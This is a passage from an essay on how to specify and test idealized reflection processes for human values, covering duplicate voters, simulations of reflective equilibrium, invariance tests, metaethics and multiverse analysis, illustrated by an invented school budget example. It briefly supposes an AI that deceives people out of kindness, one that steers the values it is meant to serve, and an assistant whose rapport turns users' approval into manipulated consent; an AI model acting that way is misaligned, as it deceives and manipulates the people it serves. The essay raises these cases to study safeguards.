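These are duplicate options, however, and the argument for ignoring them is that a near-copy of an answer adds little evidence about what people want. That argument also applies to duplicate people if we consult people only for evidence. A copy that reasons exactly like the original adds none, just as the second neighbour's report of a puddle added none when both neighbours were repeating the caretaker. But people also count because their lives can go well or badly. Unlike a copy of an answer, a copy of a person may be able to suffer, and two copies in pain are plausibly twice as bad as one.

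Applying the remedy to people would also have odd results. The 60 parents who want the pool all have the same ranking, as do the 40 who want the library. If people with the same ranking had to share one vote, the two groups would tie, and a lone parent who wanted to close both and buy a tank would count as much as all 60 who want the pool. We could apply the rule only to literal copies, but copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences, so someone would have to decide when they become two people.

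It is easier to defend a narrower rule that makes copies created after the process is announced share the original's vote. Under this rule, nobody can gain influence by copying themselves, whatever their values. Whether to count existing copies that live separate lives is still disputed.

### Does reflection erase different starting points?

If reflection led everyone to the same conclusions, these disputes would matter much less, because almost any starting population would give the same result. Philosophers have tested this idea by simulating people who seek reflective equilibrium between their principles and their particular judgments.

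Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model that Beisbart, Betz and Brun published in 2021. Each simulated person has a set of commitments, which are sentences they accept or reject, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Valid arguments connect the sentences. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

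Account measures how well the theory implies the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when the commitments stay close to the original ones. The person chooses the best theory for their commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and so on until nothing changes. The person is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher and the theory implies exactly their commitments.

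For example, suppose someone starts out believing that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert the runaway trolley, and that nobody may push the stranger off the footbridge. The principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one implies the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second. In the model, this person adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all.

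For the main experiment, Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each about seven abstract sentences, and tried two random sets of starting commitments for each. Of these 26,000 starts, 13,621 reached full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) reached only one. The others could reach more than one because the model breaks ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, each start led to only one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%) both starts led to the same one.

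So different starting commitments led to different conclusions in nearly three-quarters of these pairs. Freivogel considers 27% agreement respectable for random starts, and reflection did bring the pairs closer together, raising the share whose commitments could be combined without contradiction from 7% to 31%. In another experiment, he tried every possible start for 30 sets of arguments. In a typical set, about 870 starts reached full equilibrium, and they arrived at only 22 different sets of commitments. But in every set of arguments, each sentence was accepted in one equilibrium and rejected in another, so no question got the same answer from every start.

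How much people converge also depends on the weights in the score. When Freivogel gave systematicity more weight, more of the final positions were compatible. A designer could therefore make the starting population matter less by favoring systematic theories over more of people's judgments, but in the extreme this would make the population irrelevant by ignoring those judgments altogether.

#### Ten people in separate armchairs

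Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated communities of ten people who consider cases with five yes-or-no features. Each person has intuitions about some of the cases and a rule, which consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the person can change the central case, change the limit, drop the intuition or come back to the case later.

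In the model, everyone is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but ten people who started with different rules reached close to ten different equilibria. They converged well only when they shared a great deal, including their starting rule, their habits for resolving conflicts, their view of which features matter most and their order of cases. Having more intuitions made them diverge more, because it gave them more occasions to change their rules.

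Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people wouldn't converge more easily than these idealized ones. I am less sure, because their simulated people never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. This makes it easier for each person to reach an equilibrium, but it also means that they can't undo an early disagreement, as real people can.

People in these two models don't talk to each other, whereas Yudkowsky's extrapolated people would. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that such interaction explains much of the agreement in real communities. Freivogel leaves open whether it would produce consensus or polarisation. Either way, the choice of participants would also determine whose arguments everyone hears. Since both models use invented cases or sentences, their percentages don't measure how many real moral disagreements would survive reflection.

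### Finding irrelevance and requiring it

Suppose the school runs its deliberation once with parents alone and once with parents and pupils, and both groups choose the pool. This shows that including the pupils made no difference, but not that it ought to make none. If the pupils had changed the result, that wouldn't have been a fault. With two random samples of parents, we decide in advance that swapping one for the other ought to make no difference, so if they reach opposite verdicts, we need a larger sample.

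An experimental finding that the starting population makes no difference can still be valuable. If a reflection process gave the same ranking with and without animals, people who disagree about including animals could all accept that ranking. But to run the comparison, we would have to know how to extrapolate the values of an animal such as a pig. The finding would also hold only for the wording, order and other settings we used.

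It also wouldn't answer everyone who objects to being left out. Miller points out that giving a minority the vote may not change any decisions. If historians proved that women's votes wouldn't have changed any law passed in 1900, someone who cares only about the laws might conclude that excluding women made no difference, but anyone who thinks women had a right to take part would still call it an injustice.

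## Can the circularity be escaped or made harmless?

Names and places in a list were fairly easy to call irrelevant. Wording and order were harder, and the starting population was harder still. The worry about these harder choices is again that we need part of the answer before we can trust the process for finding it. An evaluator could respond by sticking to the easy cases, looking for common ground among moral views, judging the process by its own output, adjusting everything together until it fits, or leaving the decision to the people whose values are at stake.

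### Accepting only formal invariances

The most cautious evaluator requires only what follows from changing labels and units. If we swap every name along with every fact, or convert the welfare numbers together with the rule's constants, no one has grounds to object, whatever their moral view. These requirements also combine safely, because one complete relabeling followed by another is itself a complete relabeling. However many we apply, each fact stays with the person it belongs to.

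The drawback is that this excludes very little. A process that gives everything to the tallest participant would pass, because each participant's height moves with their name, and so would one that ignores everyone under forty. Who takes part, how much they learn and when they stop all remain open.

A defender can reply that weak tests still detect real faults. Some language models failed a test of this kind by changing their verdicts when two options swapped places, and nobody's moral view justifies that change. That is a good reason to run the tests, but someone still has to make the remaining choices before the process can start. An evaluator who accepts only formal invariances has no grounds for criticising those choices, including the one that favours tall people.

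### Looking for common ground

A bolder evaluator also accepts a judgment of irrelevance when every rival moral view accepts it. Let *I(m)* be the set of changes that a moral view *m* treats as irrelevant. The evaluator then uses only the changes that appear in every set:

shared irrelevance = *I(m₁)* ∩ *I(m₂)* ∩ … ∩ *I(mₙ)*

Admitting another moral view can shrink the set of changes that all admitted views call irrelevant, but can never enlarge it. Someone who cares only about total welfare calls all of these changes irrelevant: exchanging two people's names, exchanging the welfare of a worker and an idler, and exchanging the welfare of your child and a stranger's equally deserving child. Admitting someone who thinks people should get what they deserve removes the exchange between the worker and the idler. Admitting a devoted parent as well removes the exchange between the children, leaving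 only the exchange of names.

Which choices count as irrelevant therefore depends on which evaluators we admit. If we admit someone who thinks Tuesdays are auspicious, we can't even call the starting day irrelevant. Almost everyone would exclude that view, but excluding it requires a judgment about which moral views are reasonable. In 1800, many evaluators would have judged it reasonable to believe that race matters to marriage.

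*Position* looks for common ground in means instead of ends. It proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. The proposal is modeled on John Rawls's primary goods, such as income and basic liberties, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. An evaluator could use this standard to reject a briefing full of errors without taking a side between liberty and welfare.

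Honesty is a less secure part of the floor than accuracy. *Position* considers an AI which concludes that idealized humanity would sometimes endorse deceiving people out of kindness. An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would then deceive them, but the proposed floor forbids deception whatever idealized humanity wants. The floor may well be the safer rule, but it overrules anyone who thinks a kind lie is sometimes right.

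The best answer to the problem of admission is that some judgments depend much less than others on which views are on the list. "Hair colour is no reason to keep a pool" survives almost any list anyone would draw up, while "animals have no claim to take part" survives only if we leave out the many people who disagree. The evaluator can also fix the rule for admitting views before seeing which invariances it yields. This prevents the sort of gerrymandering Yudkowsky worried about, but it doesn't make the rule neutral.

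### Judging the process by its own output

If reflection improves people's values, the improved values may be the best guide to how the reflection should have gone. We could run the process first and then use *V(s)* to decide whether the settings in *s* were sound.

Two runs of idealized reflection could differ only in their starting population. The first begins with humans alone. They learn everything about pigs but give a pig's wishes no weight except where a human cares about them. They conclude that leaving animals out was harmless, because humans already represented every interest that counts. The second begins with humans and animals, assuming someone has worked out how to extrapolate a pig's wishes. It ends in values by which leaving animals out would have been a grave error, because it would have excluded most of the creatures affected by the decision.

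| Values used to judge | Verdict on starting with humans alone | Verdict on including animals |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the humans-only run | Harmless | Unnecessary, and it distorted the result |
| Output of the run with animals | A grave error | Sound |

Each run produces values that support its own starting population and condemn the other, so we can't use self-approval to decide which run to trust. We should expect this even if neither group reasoned badly, because each starting population supplied the values we then used to judge it.

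A process that nobody would defend today could also pass. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor imagines a piece of candy so delicious that many people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. To them, this might feel like being convinced of a candy-focused morality, and they would presumably recommend that everyone taste the candy as part of their reflection.

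Self-judgment is still useful because an evaluator can count it against a specification if its own output condemns it. The all-male parliaments that gave women the vote had in effect ruled against their own starting population. Similarly, if the humans-only run in the table ended with its participants regretting that they had left animals out, both outputs would favour including them. Requiring approval from rival outputs too would be stricter, but neither start in the table would qualify. We would also have to decide which rivals may judge, including whether the candy eaters may.

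### Revising everything together

An evaluator could treat both the judgments of irrelevance and the output of reflection as provisional and revise them until they fit together. This extends reflective equilibrium from people's principles and particular judgments to the process of reflection itself.

Suppose the evaluator of the school's deliberation assumes it makes no difference whether parents read the budget or visit the pool first. But those who read the budget first choose the library, and those who visit first choose the pool. The evaluator learns that the sixty-page budget left those who read it first too tired to talk to the swimmers, so the evaluator shortens the budget and keeps the assumption. But perhaps visiting first helped parents understand the budget, because they had seen the boiler that "plant maintenance" pays for. In that case it makes more sense to keep the process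 and drop the assumption.

Scientists have made progress despite a similar circularity. Nobody could check an early thermometer against the true temperature, because finding the true temperature took a thermometer. In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. The readings of air thermometers matched more closely than those of mercury ones, which gave him a reason to prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature.

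But Regnault's instruments were all responding to the same heat, and moral starting points may have no such common cause. Simulated people who sought reflective equilibrium from different starting commitments mostly reached different views. Real evaluators could diverge in the same way, each with a coherent set of beliefs. One who is sure that pigs matter will treat an output that neglects them as evidence against starting with humans alone, while another who is sure that only humans have a claim to take part will treat the same output as a discovery about pigs.

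Joint revision is still better than self-certification because it gives us more ways to find out that we are wrong. The claim that order is irrelevant has to fit what we know about memory and teaching as well as our judgments about fair hearings, and a conflict with any of these can count against it. We can also reject an output because we are more confident that it is wrong than that the process was sound.

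Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that the revision should never stop. On this account, a specification of values becomes dangerous when it closes, meaning that it stops changing in response to what it governs. Regular updates only replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot", because the system pursues a fixed target between them. The concepts have to be open to revision too. For example, designers might teach an AI assistant to obtain consent, meaning explicit approval. If the assistant later builds such a rapport with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, the designers need a distinction they hadn't thought of before, between approval and unmanipulated approval.

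Spizzirri does not settle whether anyone can build a system that stays open in this way. Even if someone can, its designers will have to distinguish good reasons for revising values from mere influences on those values. That requires further judgments of relevance, although the designers could at least correct these judgments later.

### Deferring to people's own preferences about reflection

Perhaps the evaluator shouldn't make these decisions for other people. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual conditions of idealization, such as full information, no pressure and enough time to ponder, are themselves meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences. Someone might feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of life, and so want a different kind of reflection. People also care how their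 preferences change. A man may be glad if a year of volunteering makes him more generous, but object to subliminal messages that have the same effect.

Preferences about reflection can conflict like any others. Suppose Ann trusts her calm judgment on weekdays and her passions at weekends. We could ask how she would like to settle the conflict, but her answer may depend on the day we ask, so we would need another preference to decide which answer to follow. Spizzirri argues that this regress either ends in an arbitrary choice or never ends. It is probably best to accept a stopping point and be modest about it. Every procedure rests somewhere on a step that nobody has checked, and a preference that Ann still holds after hearing about the alternatives is a better stopping point than one a designer picked for her.

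But a preference doesn't gain authority just by being about another preference. A woman might care enormously about her unreliable brother and mildly wish that she cared less. Franklin and colleagues hold that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. That seems right, but then somebody has to weigh the two.

Deference can also preserve the mistakes that reflection was supposed to correct. A member of a sect may prefer never to hear its critics. Respecting that preference may leave his idealized values resting on false beliefs, but overriding it means no longer deferring to him. Connie Rosati's theory, as Sobel describes it, appeals to what we would want under conditions that we find authoritative, at least when we are sober and aware. This lets people choose their own conditions, but the theory still restricts which states of mind count when they choose.

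### How metaethics changes the question

What it means to call a factor irrelevant depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true.

If there is a moral truth independent of what anyone thinks, we reflect to discover it, much as we read a watch to find out the time in Enoch's analogy. A factor is then irrelevant if it doesn't track the moral truth. If two runs of reflection give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong.

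If a person's values depend on that person, there is no independent truth to track, so an irrelevant factor is one whose influence the person disowns. Someone who discovers that she ranks liberty first only because she began reflecting on a Tuesday will probably want to reconsider. If she heard about liberty from her grandmother, she may be happy with that influence.

Moral realism, the belief in an independent moral truth, makes the circularity easier to understand but not to avoid. Spizzirri grants that under realism the task is to estimate values rather than specify them. But realists disagree radically about what the moral facts are, and we would still need to know whether a process was tracking those facts or our biases.

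Constructivists, such as the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, hold that a rational procedure produces moral truths. Spizzirri argues that an evaluator could not simply write this procedure down, because they would first have to choose between the competing versions of constructivism held by Korsgaard, T. M. Scanlon and Jürgen Habermas.

#### Why idealize at all?

Sobel presents Enoch's 2005 challenge as a dilemma for people who think that a person's desires determine what is good for her. Appealing to her actual desires has an obvious rationale but gives absurd results, since she may desperately want to marry a high-school sweetheart with whom she would be miserable. Appealing to the desires she would have with better information gives more sensible results, but Enoch sees no reason to prefer those desires unless they are a better guide to what is good for her independently of what she desires.

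Sobel answers that informed desires are more truly desires for their object. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. He also doubts that anyone would choose idealization to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

Enoch had suggested that only our actual desires are properly connected to us. Sobel thinks we rarely feel alienated from the desires we would have if we knew more. He writes that it would take "a genuinely weird person" to avoid asking locals about restaurants because the resulting desires might feel alien. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

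Sobel's rationale gives us grounds to criticise a misleading briefing, as well as some order effects. But it doesn't help us choose the weights or the starting population, because two groups can picture a policy perfectly and still want different things.

Enoch also concedes that his objection does not apply to people who openly propose to revise our concept of value instead of describing the one we have. The designers of a reflection process can avoid the objection this way, since they need a procedure and not a definition of "good". They then have to defend the procedure as something they chose.

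#### Can idealization give anyone a privileged standard?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that idealization can do what its supporters want. In a passage that Gloor quotes, he says it is ill-suited to providing "a privileged and authoritative (even if subjective) standard of value". He thinks a more mundane picture remains, in which people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and are ultimately responsible for choosing how much authority to give the results of various kinds of reflection.

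Carlsmith and Sobel can both criticise someone who feeds her dog chocolate because she thinks it is healthy. Once she has all the facts, Sobel gives her desires special authority over what is good for her, while Carlsmith thinks they have only as much authority as she chooses to give them. An evaluator who agrees with Carlsmith can help her see what influenced her, but can't tell her that she was wrong to accept the influence.

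### Pitfalls and judgment calls

Gloor largely agrees with Carlsmith, but thinks some of what we learn in reflection does work like discovery. To show how many decisions reflection requires, he describes what might be his favourite place for it, a cosy mansion by a lake with a superintelligent AI adviser. You could experiment on copies of yourself there, for example to find out what you would value if you had read Peter Singer after LessWrong instead of before. Gloor notes that even the adviser couldn't be completely neutral, since it would need some method for doing philosophy.

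He distinguishes pitfalls, which a careful designer could avoid at least in theory, from judgment calls, which somebody has to make. The pitfalls include losing centuries to pleasure simulations, attackers who tamper with the reflection, and advisers who exert subtle pressure. The judgment calls include who keeps you company, whether to enhance your own mind, and the order in which you meet new considerations.

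Pausing the outside world while you reflect involves a judgment call that is easy to overlook. During the pause, there is nobody to lift out of poverty and no factory farm to shut down. Gloor suspects that without this urgency you would be less likely to commit fully to a cause. The lack of urgency may have removed a distortion, or it may have removed the experience that would have shown you why the cause mattered, and more information about the world won't tell you which.

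This distinction is useful because an evaluator can report a pitfall as a fault, whereas a judgment call needs a defence. But Gloor sometimes draws it in the wrong place. He counts the order of arguments as a judgment call, but an order that leaves people unable to remember half of them is a defect that a designer could fix. He counts unfairly persuasive arguments as a pitfall, but identifying them takes a judgment call. If a novel turns most of its readers into egoists, we have to judge whether it exploited a weakness in human psychology or made a good case.

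### When there is no single answer

In the piece *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses an old survey to argue that people often have no settled values for reflection to reveal. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* reports how Americans in 1950 answered two questions about press freedom, depending on which came first:

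| Question asked first | Communist journalists may report freely from the US | American journalists may report freely from the USSR |
|---|---|---|
| About communist journalists | 36% | 66% |
| About American journalists | 73% | 90% |

Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answers were the real ones. Most people had some attachment to a free press and some to their country, and the first question brought out one of these attachments more than the other.

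The results fit that explanation, since in each order people's second answers moved towards their first, as if they wanted to treat the two sides alike. When the question about them came second rather than first, support for American journalists fell from 90% to 66% and support for communist journalists rose from 36% to 73%. But people could treat both sides alike by admitting both groups of journalists or neither. Showing people the two questions together would remove the order effect, but we still wouldn't know whether they had held the resulting answer all along.

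If such details can determine people's values, then anyone who controls the details can steer those values. Armstrong worries about an AI that has to satisfy human values and can also influence what they become. The AI has to learn from some facts that can be changed, because otherwise it wouldn't know what to aim for. He concludes that making human values fully rigorous "is not value-free". For example, someone who asks whether our drunken behaviour reveals our true values has to decide whether it should, and will probably decide that sober. A commenter mentions a legend that the ancient Sumerians considered each decision both drunk and sober, and acted only on what they agreed to in both states. (Herodotus told the story about the Persians.) This applies the method of common ground within one person, and it doesn't settle anything on which the two states disagree.

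*Societal and technological progress* (2025) questions the assumption that an idealized state would reflect human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. It connects this assumption with Richard Rorty's phrase about a clearer vision of "something true and deep", and instead pictures progress as a patchwork quilt. An evaluator who agrees could accept several outputs and stop looking for an error to explain why they differ.

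Someone might still prefer to bet on a single answer. If there is a moral truth, treating divergence as error may help us find it, and if there isn't, we might seem to lose nothing. Gloor thinks this bet makes sense for people who have no firm convictions yet. But people who have already built their lives around a moral view have something to lose, because they might give it up for the result of a process that could easily have come out differently.

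### How much of the circle remains?

Formal invariances remove the circularity for the few choices they cover, because we can accept them without assuming any answer that the reflection is supposed to find. Relying on judgments that every contending view accepts can also avoid the circularity, but deciding which views count as contenders raises it again. If moral realism were true, our judgments about which choices are irrelevant could be correct or incorrect, but that alone wouldn't give us a way to check them.

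Joint revision widens the circle, which helps because a mistaken judgment of irrelevance then has more chances to conflict with something we know. But two people can still reach incompatible results this way. Self-certification does not widen the circle, and it can rule out only specifications that fail by their own standards.

Deferring to people's own preferences about reflection produces several outputs, because different people will choose different procedures, and the same person will choose differently in different moods. Carlsmith's and Armstrong's views also allow for several outputs with no fact about which is correct. The circularity is then less harmful, because nobody has to present one specification as correct. But Spizzirri points out that a system with several unranked options must still act. It can weight them, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Even if the parents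 agreed that "keep the library" and "keep the pool" were both reasonable conclusions, the school would still have to close one.

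## How should disputed choices be tested and reported?

The school can't wait for everyone to agree on whether pupils should have a say, but it can check whether giving them one would change the decision. An evaluator can run the same check on any disputed choice, meaning a specification choice that some reasonable moral views count as relevant and others don't.

Statisticians face a similar problem when they analyse data. They must decide which readings to discard as errors and which background facts to adjust for, among other things. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) notes that such choices are often defensible but rarely rest on strong theory. To address this, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis in 2016, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis instead of one. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: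 list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, discard the combinations that make no sense, and run the rest.

For example, researchers reported in 2014 that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than those with masculine names. Uri Simonsohn and colleagues later considered 1,728 versions of the analysis, which differed in choices such as whether to leave out the deadliest storms and how to score a name's femininity. The finding depended on such choices, as Linde, Sun and Chan recount in *IPMAN* (2026).

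### Sorting the choices first

Running every version can bury the right answer. Suppose an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is better every time. Then only one of the 32 versions gets all five right. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, therefore ask researchers to sort their decisions into three classes before combining anything:

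| Class | What the researcher knows | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principled equivalence (Type E) | The options should work about equally well | Put them all in one set | Which common cutoff to use for discarding extreme readings |
| Principled nonequivalence (Type N) | Some options suit the question better | Drop the worse ones, or analyse them separately | One imperfect marker of inflammation, or several combined |
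| Uncertainty (Type U) | The options may well differ, but nobody can say which is better | Analyse each one separately | Whether to adjust for fatigue |

The examples come from a simulated study of 300 people on whether inflammation causes depression. Because the data were simulated, the direct effect was known to be 0.20 (on a scale where 0 means no effect).

The difficult decision is whether to adjust for fatigue, which means comparing people who are equally tired. If inflammation makes people tired and tiredness makes them depressed, adjusting helps to isolate the direct effect of inflammation on depression, which the imaginary researchers want. But if inflammation and depression both make people tired, adjusting is misleading. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be tired because they are depressed, so inflammation will seem to protect against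 depression. Both causal explanations fit the data equally well.

Del Giudice and Gangestad first mechanically ran every combination of 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of adjustments and four ways of treating extreme readings. The median of the 1,216 results was 0.01, which would have persuaded many readers that inflammation has no effect. They then sorted the decisions, which left two sets of six results. Without the adjustment for fatigue, the results ran from 0.14 to 0.16, somewhat below 0.20 because the markers measure inflammation imperfectly. With the adjustment, they ran from −0.04 to 0.01. The decision about fatigue therefore determined whether there seemed to be an effect, while the cutoff for extreme readings hardly mattered.

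### The argument over pooling

In 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether to reduce the hundreds of results from a multiverse analysis to one number, such as their average or the percentage that support a claim, or to use them only to find out which decisions matter. Linde, Sun and Chan call the first approach estimate-centric and the second specification-centric. They cite a review by Martin Modrák, who found that about a quarter of multiverse analyses lean towards the estimate-centric approach.

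Pooling has advantages. Someone who tries many versions of an analysis and publishes the most striking one will often publish a fluke. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo 2026) reports that when the sociologists John Muñoz and Cristobal Young simulated this with 50 candidate variables and 100 observations, checking findings against the other versions reduced false positives from 11.3% to 4.4%. Pooling is also harmless when nearly all the versions agree. Julia Rohrer and colleagues used a multiverse to argue that birth order has little to do with personality, and for almost every trait the vast majority of versions found no significant difference.

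Problems arise when the versions disagree. Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas produced 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and concluded that many well-studied findings were fragile. Katrin Auspurg objected that most of the versions were bad. When she applied stricter rules to one of their topics, only 1,152 of 92,160 versions passed. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". That is true, but it is also a reason not to count every version equally.

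Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, think a multiverse is good for showing that a study could have come out differently, but advise against taking it too seriously as a way to find the right answer. They worry about what Brian Hall and colleagues called the "illusion of probability", in which readers take the most frequent result to be the most likely one. How often a result appears depends on which versions of the analysis researchers chose to include. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski ran a multiverse on teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology, and concluded that any association was small. Jean Twenge and colleagues ran their own versions on the same data sets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being.

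Pooling can also hide agreement. Okubo examined whether union members earn more because they belong to a union. Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for a worker's occupation, since joining a union may change what job someone does. When Okubo pooled all versions of the analysis, the finding looked fragile, and one estimate in five was negative. But when he grouped the versions by the causal story behind them, the estimated wage premium was positive and statistically significant under all six stories he could test this way, though the data couldn't test a seventh. People who disagreed about occupation could therefore have agreed that the premium exists.

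### Where the comparison with values breaks down

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, by Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), offers a more refined way to pool results. It represents each version's result as a probability distribution and finds a distribution that is close to all of them. Saraceno and Calcagnì require every version to estimate the same quantity, or comparable ones, because otherwise the distances between the results may reflect differences in the questions the versions address.

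Statisticians can usually meet this requirement. Inflammation has some effect on depression whether or not anyone measures it properly, and rival analyses are better or worse attempts to estimate it. Sometimes statisticians can check their analyses against an experiment. Okubo reanalysed a job training programme for which estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The estimates of a loss came from analyses that ignored what people had earned before the programme, and he could reject these by comparing them with the experimental results.

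We can't determine by experiment what share of a school's building fund should go to the pool. Unless there is an independent moral truth, the parents' answer and the joint answer of parents and pupils address different questions, so their average may not answer either one.

The comparison still works for choices that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Once we fix who takes part, equivalent wordings are different ways of finding out what the same people think, so it makes sense to average over them. Disputed choices resemble Type U decisions, except that further evidence may never settle them. A statistician who is unsure about fatigue can design a better study, but people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether pupils should have a say.

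### Classifying a choice in five steps

With that difference in mind, an evaluator can adapt the three classes to a reflection process:

1. **State the change exactly.** "We varied the wording" is too vague. "We replaced ' 60% of families use the pool' with '40% of families don't use the pool'" lets other people check the change and repeat it.
2. **Ask whether any fact changes with it.** This includes facts that listeners could infer from the choice of words or the order of speakers. If the change also gives people new information, separate the two or describe it as a change of information.
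3. **Name a moral view that would object.** The objection should be to treating the two settings as interchangeable, and it should come with a reason.
4. **Classify the choice before seeing any outputs.** Write down the class and the reason for it where others can read them.
5. **Run the combinations and report the results separately for each setting of a disputed choice.**

Naming an objector is the step that needs the most imagination. Okubo's rules for listing rival causal stories are a useful model. He advises researchers to ask the colleague most likely to dispute a finding how the world would have to work for it to fail. He doesn't accept "someone might disagree" as a reason to add a story, but he wants the list to include the defensible story least favourable to the researcher. A school governor who hopes to save the pool should likewise ask the pool's fiercest critic which choices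 matter.

If nobody can raise a serious objection to treating the settings as equivalent, the evaluator can classify them that way. If every competing view prefers the same setting, such as a briefing without errors, the settings are not equivalent and the evaluator should drop the worse one. If the views disagree about which setting is better, the choice is disputed.

Some choices will still be hard to classify. Linde and colleagues, in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, struggled with the choice between several algorithms for classifying sentences from politicians. One algorithm had scored best on a standard test, which suggested that the others were inferior. They treated the algorithms as equivalent anyway, because the test didn't show how an algorithm's mistakes would distort the later analysis. They admit that others could object, but readers can dispute their stated reason.

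When in doubt, it is safer to call a choice disputed, because wrongly calling it equivalent can hide a disagreement. The only harm in wrongly calling it disputed is a longer report, but the report can become much longer, since ten disputed choices with two settings each produce 1,024 combinations. Rohrer and colleagues raise a similar objection to running separate analyses for every Type U decision. Linde, Sun and Chan propose drawing the combinations as a tree and pruning the branches that make little difference to the results. They acknowledge that deciding which branches are influential enough to keep is "a value judgment, not a scientific one". The evaluator can make that judgment easier to check by first stating what question the results are needed to answer.

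### An invented example with twelve outputs

Suppose a school wants to divide its building fund between the pool and the library. Its reflection process outputs the share that goes to the pool. A new boiler for the pool would cost 40% of the fund, so the school asks whether the pool's share exceeds 40%. The numbers are invented.

The evaluator varies three choices. The participants are parents (population A), parents and staff (B), or parents and pupils (C). The briefing mentions either the families who don't use the pool or those who do, and the case for the pool comes either first or last. Before running the test, the evaluator classifies the two wordings and the two orders as equivalent, and the choice of population as disputed.

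On average, the populations give the pool 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The wording moves the share down or up by 0.05, and the order moves it down or up by 0.02:

| Population | "Don't use", pool first | "Don't use", pool last | "Use", pool first | "Use", pool last | More than 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: parents | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | Never |
| B: parents and staff | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.57 | Always |
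| C: parents and pupils | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 | Always |

Only the choice of population affects the answer. The evaluator can report that parents alone would not fund the boiler, that either larger group would, and that wording and order make no difference. The school must then decide whether parents alone should settle the matter, but it doesn't have to choose between including the staff and including the pupils, because the result is the same either way.

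If the evaluator pools all twelve outputs instead, the average is 0.50 and the answer seems to be yes by a wide margin. That average doesn't show that the parents' answer was no under every wording and order.

The average also depends on how the evaluator lists the populations. Suppose someone replaces "parents" with four variants, such as the parents on the school roll in September, October, November and December, and each variant gives the pool 0.30 on average. The new average is:

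(4 × 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.70) / 6 = 0.40

The average no longer exceeds 0.40, so the school would not buy the boiler. The percentage of outputs that favour buying it falls from 67% to 33%. Nobody has changed their mind about the pool, but the longer list gives the parents' view two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. If the school must average, it should choose the weights openly and report when the answer would change. When B and C have equal weight, the average exceeds 0.40 as long as A has less than two-thirds of the weight.

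#### How much does each choice matter?

Okubo uses a formula that splits the variance of the results, a measure of how spread out they are, into two parts. Here it gives:

total variance = variance within populations + variance between populations

0.0296 = 0.0029 + 0.0267

The population therefore accounts for about 90% of the variance. Listing four variants of A changes this only to 89%, so in this example the percentage is much less sensitive to the list than the average is. Okubo warns that the percentage still depends on the list and the weights, and that it can be high by chance when the results within each group are very close together.

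A large multiverse is harder to read than this table. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) describes how researchers often fit a statistical model to the results to estimate each decision's influence. If the model fits badly, it can attribute influence to the wrong decision.

Even a correct percentage doesn't show whether the school's answer depends on the population. If the boiler cost 10% of the fund, the population would still account for 90% of the variance, but every output would be yes. If the boiler cost half the fund, the answer would always be no for A and yes for C, but for B it would be yes only when the briefing mentioned the families who use the pool. Since the evaluator had classified the two wordings as equivalent, their effect on B's answer would be a fault to fix before anyone relied on it.

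If the boiler cost 35% of the fund, A would say yes only with both the favourable wording and the favourable order. An evaluator who started from 0.23 and changed one at a time would get 0.33 and 0.27, both below 0.35, and would miss the 0.37 from changing both. This is why the last step includes running the combinations.

The evaluator should also repeat some runs unchanged, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did, to measure chance variation. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. They repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only where the patients and their characteristics appeared on the screen. On the controversial questions, people departed from their own usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time. Individual changes of mind may cancel out in a large group,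 so the evaluator needs to measure repeatedly the share of the group giving each answer.

### How the test can still mislead

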